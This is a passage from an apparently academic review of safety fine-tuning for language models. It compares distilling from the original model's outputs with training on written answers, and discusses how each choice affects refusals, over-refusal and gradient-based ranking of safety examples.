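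The pattern makes sense if an example's effect depends on how its answer differs from what the model would have said. An answer labelled safe may still engage with a harmful request or give vague advice. A model that would have refused the request learns to engage with it, while a model that would have given dangerous instructions has less safety to lose. Mistral, the least safe of the four models, was the only one that BeaverTails didn't harm.

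### Choosing the example and the target together

A developer can find out what the original model does with each example by running it once over the safety pool. The right training target then depends on the result:

| What the original model does | Matching its outputs | Training on a good written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses a harmful request | Keeps the refusal | Strengthens refusal, perhaps too broadly |
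| Answers a harmful request | Preserves the failure | Teaches the model to refuse |
| Answers a harmless request | Keeps the helpful answer | Keeps it helpful, but may change its style |
| Refuses a harmless request | Preserves over-refusal | Teaches the model to help |

Distillation needs the filter that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used, because a harmful request that the original model answers would teach the new model to keep answering it. When training on written answers, the same filter removes the examples that could correct the original model's mistakes. A mixed design could match the original model's outputs wherever it behaves well and use written answers only where it fails. López-Ávila and colleagues do something similar by training on refusals for harmful requests and matching the original model's outputs for harmless ones. Nobody has compared such a design with the four conditions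 in the factorial study.

The choice of target also affects the selection scores from earlier sections. Under distillation, every safety example has a zero gradient at the original model, so $g_s \cdot g_T$ and $g_h \cdot g_s$ are zero for all of them and can't be used to rank them before training. The developer would have to train the model briefly on the task and then check which safety examples had outputs that were starting to drift. Scores computed from the ordinary loss would still produce a ranking, but for a different kind of training than the developer planned to use. In Yi and colleagues' experiments, matching the original model's outputs worked with only ten examples, so a ranking suited to distillation might add little.
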